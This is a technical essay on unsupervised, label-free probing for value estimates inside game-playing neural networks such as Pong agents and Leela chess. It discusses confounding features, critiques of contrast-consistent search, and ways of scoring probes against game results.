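$$L = \left(f(s) + f(s')\right)^2 + \alpha\left[(1 - |f(s)|)^2 + (1 - |f(s')|)^2\right]$$

The part weighted by α, which they call the informative term, discourages values of 0. As a baseline, they also fitted a probe to each layer, using the value head's outputs as labels.

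In the value network, the label-free probe found value-like directions, but only in late layers and with particular versions of the informative term. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, although the labelled probes did find value there. Dumas and colleagues found that these two ball features were also very prominent in the middle layers, which they had probed before a reader suggested that those layers might be a better place to look than the last one.

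The loss formula makes this result less surprising. Suppose a feature is +1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the opponent's. Its values in the two views are always 1 and −1, so its loss is 0. But the agent's value network predicted a roughly even game until the ball had passed a player, and a value of 0 in both views has a loss of 2α. For any positive α, a probe that reproduced the agent's value estimate would therefore have a higher loss than one that tracked the ball. This may be why changing α didn't help much.

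The labelled result is also hard to interpret. Dumas and colleagues judged their probes from visualisations and didn't score them against the value head or the actual rewards. Since the labels hardly changed until the ball had passed a player, a labelled probe could have done well just by detecting a ball behind the paddle. The reader also suggested testing the probes on artificial scenes in which the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance, which would have helped to show whether this was happening.

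They thought normalising the activations might remove the obvious features in a game as simple as Pong, but that more complex games might require some supervision. They never tested normalisation properly.

A successor constraint on the probe would have provided some evidence against the ball features. From one player's view, the value should stay the same on average from one frame to the next, whereas the side the ball is on changes predictably when it crosses the middle. But if the ball crosses once every 50 frames, the feature jumps by 2 each time, and the average squared error is only 4/50, or 0.08. The feature's variance is 1, so *R* is also 0.08, which is low enough that a feature can look consistent simply because it rarely changes.

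### Any expected outcome fits the average form

In chess, it's possible to work out which features satisfy the average form exactly. Take any number *Z* that the finished game determines, counted from White's side. Let *f*(*s*) be the average of *Z* over all the games the policy might play from *s*, with the sign reversed if Black is to move. The average before a move equals the average after it, weighted by the probabilities of the moves, and the sign flips with the turn. Therefore

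$$f(s) = -\sum_m p(m)\,f(s_m)$$

whatever *Z* is. Value is the case in which *Z* is the result of the game. Hänni's remark about lotteries, that the relations also hold for the expectation of any random variable, applies here directly.

The simplest unwanted case is a constant, *Z* = *c*. The feature is then +*c* whenever White is to move and −*c* whenever Black is to move. It satisfies the average form in every position, so *R* is exactly 0. A variance term makes the problem worse, because a feature with outputs between −1 and +1 has the highest variance when it is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Many networks probably contain this feature. For example, to write legal moves, Karvonen's text predictor has to keep track of whose turn it is.

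Colour symmetry rules out a feature that only tracks whose turn it is, with value *c* when White is to move and −*c* when Black is. The mirrored position has the other colour to move, so the constraint requires *c* = −*c*, and *c* must be 0. This can matter even for networks that receive every board from the mover's side, if their input also marks which colour is to move. One can instead average the activations separately for White's and Black's turns and subtract the matching average from each board's activations. This also removes White's small average advantage from moving first, but that loss is minor.

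The expected final material difference is harder to exclude. Here *Z* is White's material minus Black's at the end of the game, counted in the usual points. Suppose White plays one move with probability 0.7 and then finishes 2 points ahead on average, and plays another with probability 0.3 and then finishes 1 point behind on average. White's expected lead is 1.1 points. The successors are worth −2 and +1 to Black, so the average form also gives −(0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1) = 1.1. Swapping the colours doesn't change the mover's expected lead, so the feature satisfies colour symmetry too. It also varies a lot between positions, so a variance term doesn't exclude it either.

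Known values for finished games rule out a feature that only tracks material, because material and result sometimes disagree. A player can sacrifice a queen and give checkmate while behind in material, and a player who is a queen ahead can stalemate the opponent and only draw. But the winner usually finishes ahead in material. If the correlation between final material and result were 0.8, a suitably scaled material feature would account for 64% of the variance in the results, and ordinary checkmates would be only weak evidence against it. The most useful finished games for this test are checkmates by the side with less material and draws in which one side is far ahead in material.

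The probe may find a mixture of these features, because any weighted sum of two features that satisfy the average form also satisfies it. For example, the probe could output a mixture of value, expected final material and the colour to move, and its *R* would be just as low.

### Features that change slowly

Present material, meaning the mover's points minus the opponent's, nearly satisfies the average form even though it isn't an expected outcome. A quiet move, one that neither captures nor promotes, only flips the sign of the material difference, so the constraint holds exactly. When captures are possible, the error is the average number of points the policy gains with its next move. If this error is typically 0.5 points and material differences have a standard deviation of 3, *R* is 0.25/9, or about 0.03. A real but noisy value estimate with an *R* of 0.04 would rank behind material.

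Exchanges of pieces help distinguish value from present material. If White has just captured a knight and Black is about to recapture, Black is 3 points behind before the recapture and level after it, but the value should hardly change because the recapture was predictable. It therefore helps to calculate the probe's error separately for positions where a capture is likely. The ordering form also helps, because present material is the same after every quiet move and so incurs a penalty whenever the policy clearly prefers one quiet move to another. The best-move form is stricter, since present material violates it whenever any capture is legal, even one that the policy would never play.

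Other slowly changing differences between the two sides, such as space or king safety, can also pass these constraints. Relative playing strength could too. Karvonen's network seems to estimate the players' ratings from their moves, and a feature for "the player to move is the stronger one" would flip sign every turn, satisfy colour symmetry, and partly predict results, because stronger players win more often.

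Comparing positions further apart would expose many of these features. From each of 300 positions, the network could play 50 continuations of 20 moves, ten by each side. If the probe measures value, its average at the end should match its value at the start. A probe that measures present material would often fail this test. For example, a winning attack by a player with no extra material will usually win some within those moves, so the probe's average for that player would rise. The test takes 300,000 runs of the network, about as many as collecting the activations for 10,000 positions. If the final values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 50 has a standard error of 0.07. The test doesn't need any game results, but it wouldn't expose a feature that stays constant for the whole game, such as which player is stronger.

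### The criticism of contrast-consistent search

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, raises the same objection for language models, with a proof that the loss doesn't single out truth. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it begins with "What". If a question has the property, the probe outputs 1 for the version that ends in "Yes" and 0 for the version that ends in "No". If it doesn't, the probe does the opposite. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

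The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would find it. The paper therefore also reports experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. A random half of the prompts had the word "Banana" added, and the rest had "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%, and many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search perfectly separated the prompts by which word they contained.

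In a more realistic experiment, each prompt also included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the one in the review. In another, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering example questions correctly unless the topic was a company, but didn't state her answer to the question being tested. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answer when the topic was a company. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

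A random word can mislead the probe even though it appears in both versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives a possible explanation. A language model may store a combination of two features, such as the random word and the appended answer, along a separate direction. This combination differs between the two versions of the question. Subtracting the average activations for each answer removes the answer but not the combination.

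The same could happen in chess, with the colour to move in place of the appended answer. A feature might be positive if it is White's turn and the queens are on the board, or Black's turn and they are gone, and negative otherwise. Subtracting separate averages for the two colours wouldn't fully remove this feature, but colour symmetry would, because mirroring a position changes the colour to move and not whether the queens are on the board.

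Farquhar and colleagues also compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which here finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. It has no consistency term, but the two methods made the same predictions more often than their accuracies alone would explain. The consistency term therefore seems to contribute little, and both methods may be finding whatever is most prominent in the activations.

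Successor constraints are in principle much stronger than the constraints in contrast-consistent search, which don't link the answer to one question with the answer to another. If the average form and the anchors together cover every position, value is the only solution that satisfies them.

A sample of scattered positions loses most of this advantage. Suppose the training set contains five positions from each game, together with their immediate successors. For any property *h*, one could assign *h*(*s*) to each sampled position *s* and −*h*(*s*) to all its successors. Almost every constraint would hold, for the same reason as in the proof about language models. Only the anchors, occasional overlaps between positions and the limited flexibility of a linear probe would prevent this. Sampling consecutive positions would link the constraints but cover far fewer games. A complete game of 80 moves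 requires about 2,480 runs of the network, so the 310,000 runs needed for 10,000 scattered positions would cover only 125 complete games. A mixture of scattered positions and complete games may be the best compromise.

### Replies and newer methods

One reply to the criticism is that only a few features will satisfy the constraints, so a researcher can list them and check each one. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this idea to Burns and disagree with it. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a language model predict text, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

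The closest equivalent in chess is the expected result when someone else plays on. A network trained on human games may represent both how a beginner would fare from a position and how a master would. These values agree at checkmate and satisfy colour symmetry, and they differ only in the probabilities of future moves used to compute them. The average form uses the network's own probabilities, so it favours the value under the network's own play, but the differences between these values may be smaller than the probe's error.

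Schouten and Bloem showed that the confidence term in contrast-consistent search pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, whether or not these represent truth. They then reformulated the search as an eigenvalue problem, which gives a ranked list of candidate directions with a score for each. If one score stands out, the contrast pairs probably isolate a single feature.

On a set of questions about cause and effect, two directions had scores that stood out. The top one reflected whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best of 30 ordinary runs.

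The same calculation would work for the average form in chess. Without the tanh function and the constant, the ratio *R* for a direction *w* is

$$R(w) = \frac{w^{\top} C\, w}{w^{\top} S\, w}$$

Here *S* is the covariance matrix of the positions' activations. *C* is the average of $d\,d^{\top}$ over positions from which no legal move ends the game, where $d = a(s) + \sum_m p(m)\,a(s_m)$. Standard software can return all the directions in order of *R*. A researcher could take the best 20, discard those that violate colour symmetry, and use checkmates and draws to fit the weights for combining the rest. Fitting at most 20 weights instead of several hundred would make the probe less able to learn an evaluation function of its own. Nobody seems to have tried this.

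Another approach is to remove the distracting features before the search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which shares the authors Laurito and Hänni with the Pong study, groups similar pairs of statements and normalises each group separately. On the language model Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% with random words in the prompts, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. Labelled probes reached 94% and 85% respectively. The paper also reports that the distractions were generally weaker than in the original experiments, and that the result with Alice's unstated opinion didn't replicate on three other models.

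This method probably wouldn't have removed the ball features in Pong. It groups pairs by the average of their two activations, so anything with opposite signs in the two members cancels out. This is meant to keep the normalisation from removing truth, but it would also keep it from removing the side the ball is on, which has opposite signs in the two players' views.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods under less favourable conditions. In one test, a language model judged solutions to maths problems when the prompt included an answer supposedly given by a professor. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and normalising by groups did not appreciably help. Changes in punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changes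 in tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the model was asked about accuracy.

Two of their other tests have close parallels in chess:

- **Unbalanced data.** When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no method that learned from them ranked harmless commands above malicious ones more than 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training a value probe only on puzzles, in which the player to move is always better, carries a similar risk.
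- **Questions without a correct answer.** The methods were about as confident on political opinions as on maths problems, and contrast-consistent search mostly separated the two kinds of question from each other. In chess, a confidence term would cause the same problem in drawn positions.

Canavan and colleagues also combined the label-free loss with labels from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. This sometimes helped, but not reliably. Adding checkmates as anchors is similar, since a checkmate is an easy case of who is winning. They didn't test more sophisticated consistency properties, such as successor constraints.

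Another method, internal coherence maximization, doesn't use a probe. Canavan and colleagues describe it as a search for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from each other. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels when the training sets were small. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy, and it was also overconfident on political opinions.

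Even the pairs of statements can contain hidden supervision. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a method that finds a direction from the differences between true and false statements. Swapping the two statements in any pair doesn't change the direction, so the calculation doesn't use the labels, but someone had to know the facts to write the pairs. The method also doesn't determine the direction's sign. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that contrast-consistent search needs data with clear positive and negative cases. This is easier in chess, because the rules generate successor positions without anyone knowing who is winning, and a checkmate fixes the sign.

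### Confounds and controls in chess

The table lists the main features that could be mistaken for value in a chess network. The controls follow from the features' definitions, and nobody has yet tested them together on a policy network.

| Feature | What removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Colour to move | Colour symmetry, or separate averages for each colour | With separate averages, combinations of the turn and another property |
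| Expected final material | Checkmates by the side with less material, and draws with one side far ahead | A mixture with value, if the sample has few such endings |
| Present material | Positions with likely captures, clear preferences between quiet moves, and longer continuations | A small material component within a value estimate |
| Space, king safety and other slowly changing advantages | Longer continuations and known final values | Advantages that usually last until the end of the game |
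| Which player is stronger | A network that receives neither ratings nor earlier moves | The full problem in networks that read whole game records |
| Expected result under someone else's play | Only the move probabilities in the average form, and only partly | Uncertainty about whose play the value describes |

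## Scoring the probe against game results

No published study appears to have scored a label-free value probe on a chess, Go or Othello network against game results. Dumas and colleagues judged their Pong probes from visualisations, so their experiment provides no score for comparison. The scoring measures are standard in forecasting, but it is harder to decide whose games to use and what to compare the score with, because a probe can predict results fairly well just by counting pieces.

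### Whose results to use

A puzzle from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows how much the choice of game results matters. White can force checkmate by giving up the queen on c8. The smaller Leela network assigns that move a probability of 28.7%, and assigns 63.7% to capturing on a7 with the queen. After that capture, its value head gives White a 99.2% chance of losing.

Under perfect play, this position has a value of +1 for White. If the network plays both sides by drawing moves from its own probabilities, White misses the mate in most games and then probably loses, so the value is likely to be negative. If Leela searches before each move, the value is probably close to +1 again. The puzzle is one of the "forgotten" ones described earlier, and in 99.4% of those, the search that generates Leela's training games gave most of its visits to the correct move. Among human players, the result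 depends on how many notice the sacrifice. A probe that outputs −0.4 could therefore be right about games sampled from the policy and badly wrong about games played with search.

| Results | Claim they test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Games the network plays against itself from the test position | The probe reads the expected result under the network's own play | Single results are noisy |
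| Human games | The probe predicts who wins when people play on | Results also depend on ratings and clocks |
| Engine evaluations | The probe reads who is winning under very strong play | Engine scores are not expected results |

The average form describes the network playing both sides, so self-play games are the most direct test of a probe fitted with it. Each game should start from the test position, and the program should sample every move from the network's unmodified probabilities. In an endgame from *Beyond Search-Imitation*, only one of White's 24 legal moves is checkmate. The BT4 network gives that move a probability of 68.7% and gives 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. A program that samples from these probabilities misses the immediate mate in 31% of games, while one that always plays the most likely move finds it every time.

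Leela used search to choose the moves in its training games, so they can't replace new self-play games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* also points out that the network reaches different positions when it plays without search.

If results from a position have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1, the average of 64 games has a standard error of 0.1. Playing 64 games of 80 further moves from each of 500 positions takes 2.56 million runs of the network, about eight times as many as collecting the activations for 10,000 positions. For an overall score, playing one game from each of 32,000 different positions is a better use of the same computation, because the noise averages out just as well and the sample is more varied. Repeated games help measure the probe's error on particular positions.

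Human games are the natural test for a network trained on human moves. The players should have similar ratings, because otherwise a probe could score well by detecting which player is stronger. Players can also lose on time from winning positions, which complicates the scoring. Excluding all games lost on time changes the question slightly, to who wins when nobody runs out of time, so it makes sense to report results with and without them.

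Engine evaluations give every position its own label and do not depend on luck. Ruoss and colleagues published a test set of about 62,000 positions with Stockfish's evaluations. However, a formula converts these evaluations to win percentages, and it gives a lead of three pawns 75% even though many such positions are certain wins under perfect play. It also gives 100% to every forced mate that Stockfish finds, whether or not a person or a policy network would find it. Engine evaluations are therefore safer for ranking positions than as exact targets.

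### Measuring the error

Results usually count as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so the probe's value *v* first has to become an expected score:

$$e = \frac{v + 1}{2}$$

A value of 0.6 means an expected score of 0.8. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the player wins, (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 after a draw, and 0.8² = 0.64 after a loss. The Brier score is the average of these errors over all test positions, and lower is better. Another version of the Brier score uses separate win, draw and loss probabilities, but a value probe outputs only one number.

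Even a perfect probe has a Brier score above zero. If the player in this example wins 70% of games, draws 20% and loses 10%, then 0.8 is the correct expected score, and the average squared error is 0.11. If the player instead wins 60% and draws 40%, 0.8 is still correct, but the average squared error is only 0.06. Brier scores from different collections of games therefore can't be compared directly. A prediction of 0.5 would score 0.20 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, which is 0.09 worse each time. The difference between two predictors' scores on the same games measures their relative quality.

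Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. For a result *y* and an expected score *e*, it is

$$-\left[\,y \ln e + (1 - y)\ln(1 - e)\,\right]$$

With *e* at 0.8, the log loss is 0.22 after a win, 0.92 after a draw and 1.61 after a defeat. With *e* at 0.999, it is 6.9 after a defeat, so a handful of such positions can dominate the average. This could easily happen with a probe whose tanh function pushes many values close to +1 or −1. Log loss is useful for finding such errors, but the Brier score is a steadier main measure.

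Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. Kendall's tau is the share of position pairs that the probe puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so it ranges from −1 to +1. If 75% of the pairs are in the right order and the rest are in the wrong order, tau is 0.5. Game results have only three possible values, so many pairs are tied. A simpler version uses only pairs of one won and one lost position, and measures how often the probe gives the won position the higher value. Random guessing would score 50%, and a probe with its sign reversed would score less than that.

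Rank correlation is especially useful for label-free probes because their scale is often wrong. If weak anchors shrink every value to a third of its proper size, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and the expected score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Rank correlation stays the same because the order of the positions doesn't change, but the Brier score gets worse.

Calibration shows this kind of error directly. If a probe predicts an expected score of about 0.8 for 400 positions, all from different games, and the players to move actually average 0.65, the probe is overconfident in that range. Repeating this comparison across the full range of predictions gives a curve of predicted against actual scores. Good calibration isn't enough on its own, because a probe that always outputs the overall average is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between positions.

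A researcher can correct the probe's scale afterwards by fitting one or two numbers to results from the validation games. This uses labels, so the researcher should also report the uncorrected score. The correction only stretches or shifts the probe's output, so it can't do much to help a feature unrelated to value, but it can turn a probe with the sign reversed into a good one. The researcher should therefore use checkmates or the policy's preferences to set the sign before comparing the probe's output with game results.

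Rank correlation can also compare moves within one position. Ruoss and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between a network's ranking of the legal moves and Stockfish's, and averaged it over their test positions. The same calculation would test whether a probe can tell good moves from bad ones. If the probe was fitted with the ordering form, agreement with the policy's own ranking would be weak evidence of this, so the comparison should use the engine's ranking.

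### Why positions from the same game count for less

A set of 1,000 positions from 10 games contains only 10 results. If a player blunders away a winning position near the end of one game, up to 100 sensible predictions count as errors. Another 10 games could give a very different score.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

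Here *n* is the number of positions, *m* is the number taken from each game, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two positions from the same game. With 1,000 positions and 100 per game, the effective number of positions is about 20 if ρ is 0.5, and about 92 even if ρ is 0.1.

The test set from Ruoss and colleagues has 62,000 positions from 1,000 games, an average of 62 per game. If the within-game correlation ρ is 0.5, these are worth about 2,000 independent positions for predicting game results. The problem is smaller with engine evaluations because each position has its own label, but neighbouring positions are so alike that the probe still tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

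The simplest solution is to use one position from each test game, still keeping whole games out of the fitting. If games are scarce, a researcher can keep several positions per game and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole games. Calculating the difference between two predictors' scores game by game also helps, since an upset worsens both scores. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across games, 400 games give a standard error of 0.005 and 2,500 games give 0.002.

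Detecting small differences takes large samples even when every test is separate. *Beyond Search-Imitation* compared versions of a network whose puzzle accuracies differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. With 10,000 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval was about ±0.45 points, too wide to distinguish the versions, so the comparison needed 100,000.

### Splitting the scores by phase and material

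Late in a game, the result is often obvious from the position. A test set with many positions like this can make almost any probe look good, including one that only detects a large material advantage. Researchers should therefore report scores separately for the opening, middlegame and endgame.

These phases have no agreed boundary. Fluri and colleagues used a rule to select middlegames automatically. A position had to occur after move 15 and have at least 10 pieces, including more than five other than kings and pawns. It also needed either a queen or more than six such pieces. Any similar rule would work, as long as the researcher chooses it before looking at the scores.

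Within each phase, the positions should be grouped again by material balance, for example into level, one or two points apart, and three or more apart. The level positions are the most informative because a material count gives all of them an expected score of about 0.5. Positions in the middle of an exchange are best left out because the count is misleading for a move or two.

Puzzles shouldn't replace these groups. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes a version of BT4 trained only on puzzles. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 Elo points. The experiment measured move choice rather than value estimates, but it shows how poorly puzzle results can represent ordinary play.

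### What to compare the score with

A probe with a Brier score of 0.13 could be excellent or useless, depending on how other predictors do on the same positions. Besides a constant prediction of 0.5, four comparisons are useful:

- **Material count.** The usual points for each piece give a difference, and a curve fitted to the training games converts it to an expected score. This baseline uses results while the label-free probe doesn't, which makes it a slightly demanding comparison.
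- **A labelled probe on the same layer.** It has the same form as the label-free probe but trains on results. The gap between them shows how much accuracy was lost by using constraints instead of labels.
- **A value head, where one exists.** In a trial run on Leela, this shows how well the network's own evaluation predicts the same results. For an agent with separate policy and value networks, the value network can take this role.
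- **A strong engine.** Stockfish gives a good estimate of who should win. It isn't an upper limit for predicting self-play or human games, because it doesn't allow for the mistakes that those players make.

Another way to compare a probe with a value head is to let both choose moves. Ruoss and colleagues had Leela's value network evaluate every successor position and play the move that left the opponent worst off. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2418, compared with 2292 for the policy network alone. AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 and its policy network 1777. The value networks had the advantage of looking one move ahead, which took about 30 evaluations per turn. A value probe could play the same way. One that mostly measures material would grab pieces and lose quickly to strong opponents, even if it predicted the results of ordinary games fairly well.

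The following Brier scores are invented to show what to look for. Half of the positions have level material.

| Predictor | All positions | Level material | Unequal material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Material count | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Label-free probe A | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Label-free probe B | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Labelled probe | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.110 |

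Probe A is much better than a constant prediction, but only where material is unequal, so it probably measures material. Probe B is only slightly better than the material count overall, and it is worse where material is unequal. But on positions with level material, where the count doesn't help, it closes three quarters of the gap to the labelled probe. If this difference held up in separate test games, it would show that probe B measures something more than material.

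Probe B's score could still reflect only simple facts about where the pieces stand. Two of the baselines described earlier for labelled probes would test this: the linear probe on the raw board and the probe on an untrained network. If either does as well as probe B on the level positions, probe B's score is not evidence that the network learned to evaluate positions during training.

A stricter test uses positions where the probe favours the side with at least two points less material. If that side scores well over 50%, the probe can't be relying on the material count. Such positions are rare, so the test needs a lot of games. Another test is to predict results from material alone, then from material and the probe's value together, and check whether adding the probe lowers the Brier score on the test games.

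If the labelled probe beats material easily but the label-free probe doesn't, the value is readable, but the constraints have led the label-free probe to something else. If neither beats material, the layer may not contain a value estimate that a linear probe can read. If the label-free probe predicts the network's self-play results better than Stockfish does, but agrees with Stockfish's evaluations less than the value head does, that would fit the claim that the probe reads the value under the network's own play.

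### Does consistency imply accuracy?

A probe that satisfies the average form in every position, and gives the right values at the end of the game, has to be right about the network's own play. When it satisfies the average form only approximately, its errors can add up. Let *d*(*s*) be the difference between the probe's value and the true value under the policy, and let ε(*s*) be the amount by which the probe violates the average form. Since the true values satisfy that form exactly,

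$$d(s) = \varepsilon(s) - \sum_m p(m)\,d(s_m)$$

Substituting the same equation for each successor until the game ends gives

$$d(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon(s_0) - \varepsilon(s_1) + \varepsilon(s_2) - \dots\right]$$

where the average is over games played by the policy. If every violation is 0.01 in White's favour and the game lasts another 60 moves, counting both sides, the value at the start is wrong by 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for the probe's values, its *R* would be only 0.0004.

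In contrast, a probe that outputs the true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have an *R* of about 0.05. It would appear more than a hundred times less consistent, even though its values would usually be within 0.2 of the truth.

If both players have only one legal move for the next 20 moves, and the last of these checkmates White, then White is lost in all 20 positions. An evaluator that gives White +0.5 throughout satisfies 19 of the 20 constraints exactly, even though all 20 values are wrong. The error shows up only at the mating move, which a sample of scattered positions could easily miss.

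An evaluator can be perfectly consistent between moves and still predict results less accurately than a constant guess of 0.5. The feature that only tracks whose turn it is, +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is, amounts to predicting that White always wins. If White wins 40% of games, draws 30% and loses 30%, this prediction has a Brier score of 0.375, compared with 0.175 for the constant guess.

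### Leela's value head and the average form

As mentioned earlier, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares the value head's direct evaluations with policy-weighted averages over the successors. The table gives the full results. Its last column shows the win percentage minus the loss percentage, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Puzzles | Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
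| Forgotten (8,648) | Direct | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 |
| | From successors | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | −0.18 |
| Solved (23,601) | Direct | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 0.48 |
| | From successors | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 0.54 |

The averages are close, but the paper's tables for individual puzzles show that the two values can differ much more in single positions. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on c8, the direct value is −0.70, while weighting the published evaluations after each move by the policy's probabilities gives −0.42. The two figures are −0.73 and −0.28 in a puzzle where a different queen sacrifice leads to mate in two, and −0.68 and −0.55 in one where a rook sacrifice wins material.

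In all three puzzles, the direct value is lower than the value from the successors. On average, though, the direct value of forgotten puzzles is slightly higher, so it must be higher in other puzzles, and the errors partly cancel in the average. The three puzzles were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how large the typical error is. Nobody seems to have published the error for each position, or any figures for ordinary positions instead of puzzles.

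The forgotten puzzles also show that evaluations can be consistent on average and still wrong by an engine's standard. The player to move has a clearly winning move in every puzzle, and 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate, yet the direct value and the value from the successors both average below zero. The two values agree because the policy gives the winning move an average probability of only 16.9%. That move still accounts for 56% of the winning probability in the successors' average, and drawn or nearly drawn moves account for most of the rest.

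Whether −0.15 is a mistake depends on how the rest of the game is played. It may be about right if the network chooses moves from its own probabilities. But the value head was trained on the results of games played with a search, which would nearly always choose the winning move in these puzzles. The value head is therefore probably wrong too about the kind of play it was trained to predict. Comparing it with the average form wouldn't have revealed this, because the two agree.

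### Violations in Leela's searched evaluations

Fluri and colleagues tested a different Leela network and used evaluations from a 400-node search rather than the value head's direct output. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should match differed by more than each threshold, on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
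|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Mirroring with colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Rotating the board preserves the value only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no castling rights. Such positions are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated them at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. They recorded the largest difference among seven rotations and reflections, which partly explains the high rate. The low rate for mirroring is less impressive than it looks, since Leela already receives every board from the mover's side.

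The recommended-move check assumes that the evaluation describes optimal play. Even then, a small change in the evaluation after the best move is normal, because less of the game remains uncertain. Fluri and colleagues estimated this change at roughly one divided by the number of moves left, counting both sides' moves, and didn't treat differences this small as failures.

Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. With a search of 1,600 nodes, evaluations of rotated boards differed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of random positions, compared with 0.09% of positions found by a genetic algorithm that altered them to increase the difference. A value probe may have similar weaknesses that an average over ordinary games would hide.

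When two evaluations of equivalent positions differ, at least one of them must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Agreement proves much less, because assigning 0 to every position would pass all four checks. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish and concluded that a strong program's consistency doesn't necessarily correlate with the usual measures of its performance.
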